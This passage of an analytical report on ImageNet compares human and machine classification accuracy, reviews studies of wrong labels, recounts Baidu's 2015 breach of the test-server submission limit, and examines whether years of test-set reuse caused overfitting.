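AI Impacts uses A1 as its trained person but does not use A2 as its beginner. Instead, its staff tried Karpathy's public version of the interface and asked a few friends to do the same. The five participants had no time limit, and their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%, or a 19% error rate. In 2012, AlexNet became the first program to beat that median, with or without outside data. For the comparison with the trained person, AI Impacts uses a single ResNet's 4.49% error rate on the validation set in 2015.

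Five acquaintances are a weak basis for a benchmark, and the answer changes with the choice among them. Among the contest's winners on provided data:

| Beginner's error | First winner to beat it | Years until 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (worst of the five) | XRCE, 2011 | 4 |
| 19% (median) | AlexNet, 2012 | 3 |
| 12.0% (A2) | Clarifai, 2013 | 2 |
| 11% (best of the five) | GoogLeNet, 2014 | 1 |

All four are short compared with the 14 years before. The end of the range is also uncertain, because better-trained people might have stayed more accurate than the machines for another year or two.

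### People and programs on fuller labels

All of these comparisons treat the recorded label as the right answer. From 2020 on, several groups relabelled the validation images to test this assumption. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that in nearly a third of the images with several objects, the recorded label did not match the object that people thought most likely to be the main one. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a panel of experts reviewed the mistakes that the best programs still made, after merging overlapping classes.

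Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, showed crowd workers up to eight candidate labels at a time and asked which were present. The best recent programs agreed with these new judgements more often than the original labels did. But the programs had evidently also learned cues to which of several correct labels the organisers had recorded. For example, a photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Picking one of the valid labels at random would match the recorded label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two of the leading programs matched it 71% of the time. A person who practises on 500 images has little chance to learn such cues.

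The most careful comparison of people and programs used multilabel annotation, which records every valid class for an image, and allowed only one guess. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, describe a year-long experiment in which five of the researchers served as the human subjects:

- Three of them first went through 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 programs had made on 40,683 images, and marked each as correct or incorrect. In the validation set, 18.2% of the images had more than one correct label.
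- After a break of six months, all five trained on other validation images, with special exercises for dogs, monkeys, insects and other hard groups. They wrote a labelling guide of about 400 pages and consulted a dog-show judge.
- Each then labelled 2,000 images, with the guide and 100 example images per class to hand. The median time was 26 seconds an image, or 36 hours in all.

Half of the 2,000 images came from the validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that some of the same researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure. FixRes, the best program in the study, had trained on the contest's images and a billion Instagram images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

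| | Validation set | Without dogs | Objects only | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixRes | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 89.6 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 94.2 | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 94.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 96.5 |

By this measure, the five people were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the programs of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. Shankar and colleagues conclude that only the programs of 2020 matched the best person.

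The overall scores on the validation set are too close to rank FixRes against most of the people. Person E's lead over FixRes meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.037), but this is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests because E was the best of the five people tested. The results may also be biased, since the people tested helped decide which labels were valid. The team tried to limit this by hiding people's own answers from them during the final review. D and E, who had not seen the images before, did at least as well as FixRes.

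The result for objects is more certain. All five people beat FixRes by 2 to 4 points on the 590 classes that are not living things. All five missed the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, while most of the 27 images that every program missed showed objects. When the images came from ImageNetV2, FixRes lost 5.9 points, while no person's score changed by more than 1 point.

### How many labels are wrong

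In August 2026 a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague published new labels for all 50,000 validation images. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images for which no class was valid. More than one class was valid for 33.3% of the images.

Seven trained annotators labelled the images. They grouped related classes, studied the images of each class before labelling any, and saw suggestions from several programs. The share of images they gave several valid classes was well above the 11% to 22% found in earlier efforts, partly because they at first tried to mark every object they could find. Some corrections required research. For example, the annotators traced a photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that the snake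 was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same.

The organisers' own check had put the rate of wrong labels at only 0.3%. The gap probably arose because the two checks used different criteria. The organisers, like the crowd workers before them, considered only whether the recorded label was true of the image. Under that procedure, a feather boa can be accepted as a "quill", and a school bus as a "passenger car", because nobody has to choose between the two labels. Beyer and colleagues found both of these errors. Different images can't explain the gap, because the organisers had split one pool at random into validation and test images.

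The 12% figure also has problems. Volkov and colleagues rewrote class definitions that did not fit the images, so some labels are wrong only under the new definitions. Their annotators were not wildlife experts. A second round of checks was still under way when they published, though they expected only minor changes.

If 12% of the test set's labels are wrong, as in the validation set, the 2017 winner could have reached a top-5 error of 2.25% only by including the wrong label among its five guesses on at least four-fifths of the mislabelled images. A1 must have done so on more than half. This is fairly easy with five guesses when the wrong and right labels name very similar things. Programs also had the advantage of training on 1.2 million images labelled by the same procedure. Below some level, therefore, a lower top-5 error may mean only that a program has become better at reproducing the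 organisers' labels.

### Corrected labels and kinds of program

If programs gain from learning the mistakes in the original labels, correcting those labels should help the programs that relied on them least. The Prague group tested this in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, March 2026). They relabelled 31,250 images from 625 classes, leaving out most of the hard wildlife, and scored two main kinds of program on one guess per image. Supervised classifiers such as EVA-02 learn directly from the contest's training labels, while multimodal language models such as GPT-4o learn from broad collections of text and images and answer in words.

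| Program | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o (language model) | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 (language model) | 37.1% | 47.9% |

Correcting the labels shrank the gap between the best supervised classifier, EVA-02, and the best language model, GPT-4o, from 13.7 points to 7.7. Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct on images with no valid class, which raises all the corrected scores. This rule makes little difference to the comparison, since the corrected gap is 8.0 points without those images. On images with one correct label that differed from the original, GPT-4o was right on 38% and EVA-02 on 27%.

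The August labels, which cover all 1,000 classes, show the same pattern less strongly. When Volkov and colleagues left out the images with no valid class, GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points and EVA-02 gained almost nothing, so the gap narrowed from 18.8 points to 13.7. Some of the language models' apparent weakness therefore came from the labels, but most of the gap remained.

People are more like the language models in this respect, because they too learn to recognise objects mostly from other sources. Corrected labels would probably have favoured A1 over the programs of 2015, though both Prague studies scored only machines. Careful human labelling also has limits. When the Prague annotators rechecked difficult images on which GPT-4o's answer had differed from theirs, they adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time.

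## Baidu's rule breach and the reuse of the test set

In the first half of 2015, companies competed over tenths of a percentage point in top-5 error. Microsoft reported 4.94% and Google 4.82% in February, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported 4.58% in May. Baidu's team had used the test server about four times as often as the rules allowed, so the episode is a good case for judging how much such small gaps mean.

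### Why the server limited submissions

A hidden test set gives a fair score only if nobody uses its labels to build a program, but every score reveals a little about them. If a team changes its guesses for one image, submits again, and sees the error fall by 1/100,000, one of the new guesses must match the hidden label. Recovering the labels one at a time would take far too long, but a team can learn faster by changing many guesses at once and keeping the changes that improve the score.

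Suppose someone answers a test of 100,000 yes-or-no questions at random 200 times, keeps the roughly 100 attempts that scored above 50%, and takes their majority answer to each question. By this reference's own calculation, about 51% of those majority answers would be correct, or 1,000 more than expected by chance. On new questions, the same method would score 50%.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in competitions like those on Kaggle and showed that an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions. They proposed publishing a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old score, so that teams learn nothing from small fluctuations. With $n$ hidden labels, the leaderboard's error is then at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which barely grows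 with $k$.

ILSVRC had a cruder safeguard, the limit of two submissions a week. A team could get around such a limit by opening more accounts, though Blum and Hardt note that competitions' terms of use typically forbid this.

### What Baidu's team did

Ren Wu's group at Baidu built a supercomputer with 144 graphics processors. They used it to train large convolutional networks on the provided data, including high-resolution versions of the photographs and copies with altered colours, darkened edges or lens distortion. They averaged six networks to get the 4.58% error rate. In *Deep Image*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) called this "significantly better" than Google's and Microsoft's results and noted that it also beat the human estimate of 5.1%.

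The organisers noticed irregularities on the test server on 14 May and notified the team three days later. On 19 May, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group, which it did not name, had used multiple accounts to get around the submission limit. In a second announcement on 2 June, ImageNet (2015) named Baidu and reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, more than 40 of them in the five days from 15 to 19 March. The limit of two submissions a week would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

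The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's, and asked it not to submit to the server or the contest for 12 months. The request also covered localization and detection, because the tasks share some data. Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) called this a year-long ban. AFP's *Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015) stayed closer to the announcement, describing a request for a year-long time-out.

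The June announcement included an apology from Wu, who called the extra submissions a mistake and said that the team had added a note to its paper. The team later withdrew *Deep Image*, citing "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission". An internal inquiry at Baidu found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and the company dismissed that person. Baidu did not name the leader in its statement, but it had earlier told the South China Morning Post that Wu led the five-member team, according to Chen's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

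Wu then denied breaking any rules. In AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing*, he pointed to the server's upload page, which said "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". He took "you" to mean each person, which would have allowed his paper's five authors around 260 submissions over the project. He conceded that the team had twice made more than ten in a week, and said that his management had requested the public apology.

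The rule's wording was ambiguous, but Wu's reading doesn't fit the organisers' figures. Five people with two submissions a week each would have needed five accounts and made at most 10 submissions a week, but the team used 30 accounts and made 40 submissions in five days. Other teams don't seem to have read the rule his way. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, a blog post about the organisers' graphs, notes that Baidu's team made more submissions than all the others combined.

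Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, was more sympathetic. In *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), he found Wu's explanation plausible and thought the press had exaggerated the episode. He saw a big difference between looking at extra scores to learn about one's program and doing so to game the contest.

### How much the extra submissions could have gained

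The organisers complained that extra scores could help a team in two ways. The team could submit many very similar programs and report the best score, or it could use the scores to decide which methods to develop further. The following calculation, made for this report rather than by the organisers, shows that picking the best score gains surprisingly little.

For a program with an error rate of 4.58% on 100,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points. If a team submits $k$ equally good programs whose scores vary independently, the lowest measured error rate will on average be $m_k$ standard errors below the true rate, where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum is about 2.23 for 48 draws and 2.75 for 200.

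| Submissions | Gain if scores are independent | Gain if their correlation is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (allowed) | 0.15 points | 0.07 points |
| 200 (made) | 0.18 points | 0.09 points |

Real submissions from one team are correlated because its programs make many of the same mistakes. The 0.75 in the last column is only an illustration, but any positive correlation makes the gains smaller.

Baidu led Google by 0.24 points, so even 200 independent entries would not usually produce the whole lead by luck. Every team could pick the best of its permitted entries, so the advantage from breaking the rule was the difference between the two rows, at most about 0.03 points, or some 34 images. A commenter in *Baidu cheats in an AI contest*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly noted that the lead over Google need not equal the advantage from cheating.

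Other evidence suggests that the program was good. AIwire gives 5.98% as an earlier Baidu result, and the later drop of 1.4 points is far more than luck from picking the best test score can explain. Baidu's best single network had an error of 5.40%, compared with 5.71% for Microsoft's on the validation set. If Baidu's figure is also from that set, its network's lead over Microsoft's didn't come from picking the best test score.

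Using test scores to guide research is more worrying. A team that keeps and builds on every change that happens to lower its error accumulates many small lucky gains, like the random guesser in the yes-or-no test. Going from 48 submissions to 200 raises the gain from picking the best score by about a quarter, but it doubles the gain in the worst case, where the gain grows with $\sqrt{k}$. How close Baidu came to that worst case depends on what the team changed between submissions.

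*A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* identified three late clusters of submissions in the organisers' graph, one of which ended in the 4.58% result, and concluded that the team had deliberately tuned its program to the test set. But a team honestly improving its program and checking too often could have produced the same clusters. Lawrence suggested analysing the organisers' full submission record to test Wu's explanation. The organisers had said that, to stay neutral, they could not work with any team to interpret or review results.

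Similar arithmetic helps in judging gaps between teams that followed the rules. If exactly one of two programs is right on $D$ images, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about $\sqrt{D}$ images. In 2015, Microsoft beat ReCeption by 14 images. That gap would exceed two standard errors only if $D$ were below 50, which is implausible for two programs that each missed more than 3,500 images, so the result was effectively a tie. In 2017, first place beat second by 230 images. $D$ cannot exceed the two programs' combined errors, about 4,730, so that gap was at least 3.3 standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance.

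### Whether years of reuse spoiled the benchmark

The field as a whole might have overfitted even if every team had obeyed the submission limit. For years, researchers tested thousands of ideas on the same images and copied whatever scored best. The validation set's labels were public, so researchers could test on it as often as they liked.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for this by building a new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2. The photographs came from Flickr, as the originals had, and were uploaded at around the same time. Crowd workers received nearly the same instructions as before. The researchers then ran existing programs on the new images, from Fisher vectors and AlexNet to the best networks of 2018.

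Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. To find the cause, they split the change in error into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

Here $L_S$ is a program's error on the old images and $L_{S'}$ is its error on the new ones. $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors it would have on unlimited images collected in the old way and the new way. The first bracket measures overfitting to the old images, the second measures any difference in difficulty between the two collections, and the third measures chance variation in the new sample. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most.

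One program's scores can't separate overfitting from difficulty, but many programs' scores can help. Later programs had benefited from more years of tuning on the same images, so if overfitting were the cause, they should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the programs, the relationship was roughly

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2\%,$$

so each point gained on the old images was worth about 1.1 points on the new ones. The order of the programs also hardly changed.

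Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and a second experiment supports this. They built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled, which differed in how often crowd workers had agreed that an image showed its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set in the version with the least agreement, and 2.1 points higher in the version with the most. That 14-point range is as wide as the gap between the worst and best post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested, excluding a few small networks designed to match AlexNet. The new images were harder only for programs, though, since the people Shankar and colleagues tested did equally well on the old and new images.

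This is good evidence that large gains were real, but it doesn't rule out all overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse could have inflated every program's score by the same amount, and that testing for this would require new images drawn in exactly the same way as the old ones. They also rebuilt the validation set, not the hidden test set. Because the validation set was used far more, their result is reassuring for the contest, but it is indirect evidence. The new test set is also too small to check leads like Baidu's. The programs ranked first and fourth on the old images were 0.4 points apart. On the new images they ranked third and first, with the same rounded accuracy.

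### Rankings on very different images

Researchers could also have overfitted at a higher level, by inventing network designs that suit the contest's kind of photographs and little else. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this with a dataset of the same scale as ILSVRC's but otherwise as different as they could make it. Its 1,000 classes include none from ILSVRC. A program chose the images from a huge web crawl by comparing their captions with the class definitions, and no human checked them.

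They trained nine well-known designs from scratch on these images, starting with AlexNet. To avoid favoring the ranking they might be hoping for, they decided in advance to give every design the same amount of tuning. The designs ranked in the same order as on the contest's images. Accuracy was much lower, at roughly 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but the improvements over AlexNet were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.99.

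However, a ranking of nine designs is fairly easy to reproduce when their accuracies span 28 points. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that designs of similar ability can have overlapping error bars. When they trained the designs on the small images of CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped.

Progress on ImageNet has carried over less well to some other datasets. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) looked at six datasets collected for practical purposes rather than for benchmarking. On four of them, designs newer than VGG, a network from 2014, brought little or no progress. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly generated convolutional designs on several datasets. Those that did well on the contest's images also did well on pictures of insects, but tended to do worse than the others on the Powerline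 dataset. The rankings may therefore have stayed stable on ImageNot because it matches the contest's dataset in size and variety.

In a 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, who worked on both *The Ladder* and ImageNot, tried to explain why benchmarks remain useful despite so much reuse. In a related essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he concedes almost all of the critics' case, noting that machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet even though statisticians said to lock them in a vault. By his account, benchmarks worked anyway because the ranking of programs carries over from one dataset to another, even though the scores do not.

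Recht and colleagues had suggested two mechanisms that could protect a benchmark in this way, though their experiments offered little evidence for either over the other. Researchers may unintentionally act like the Ladder by building only on clear improvements. Or the networks people train may be so similar that few could do well on the test images without also doing well on other images.

Hardt's argument also depends on what data programs train on. He warns that rankings of language models are less trustworthy, because developers train them on large parts of the web and a worse model may rank higher after seeing more material that resembles the test. ILSVRC's ranking on provided data largely avoided this problem, since every team in that ranking had the same training images.
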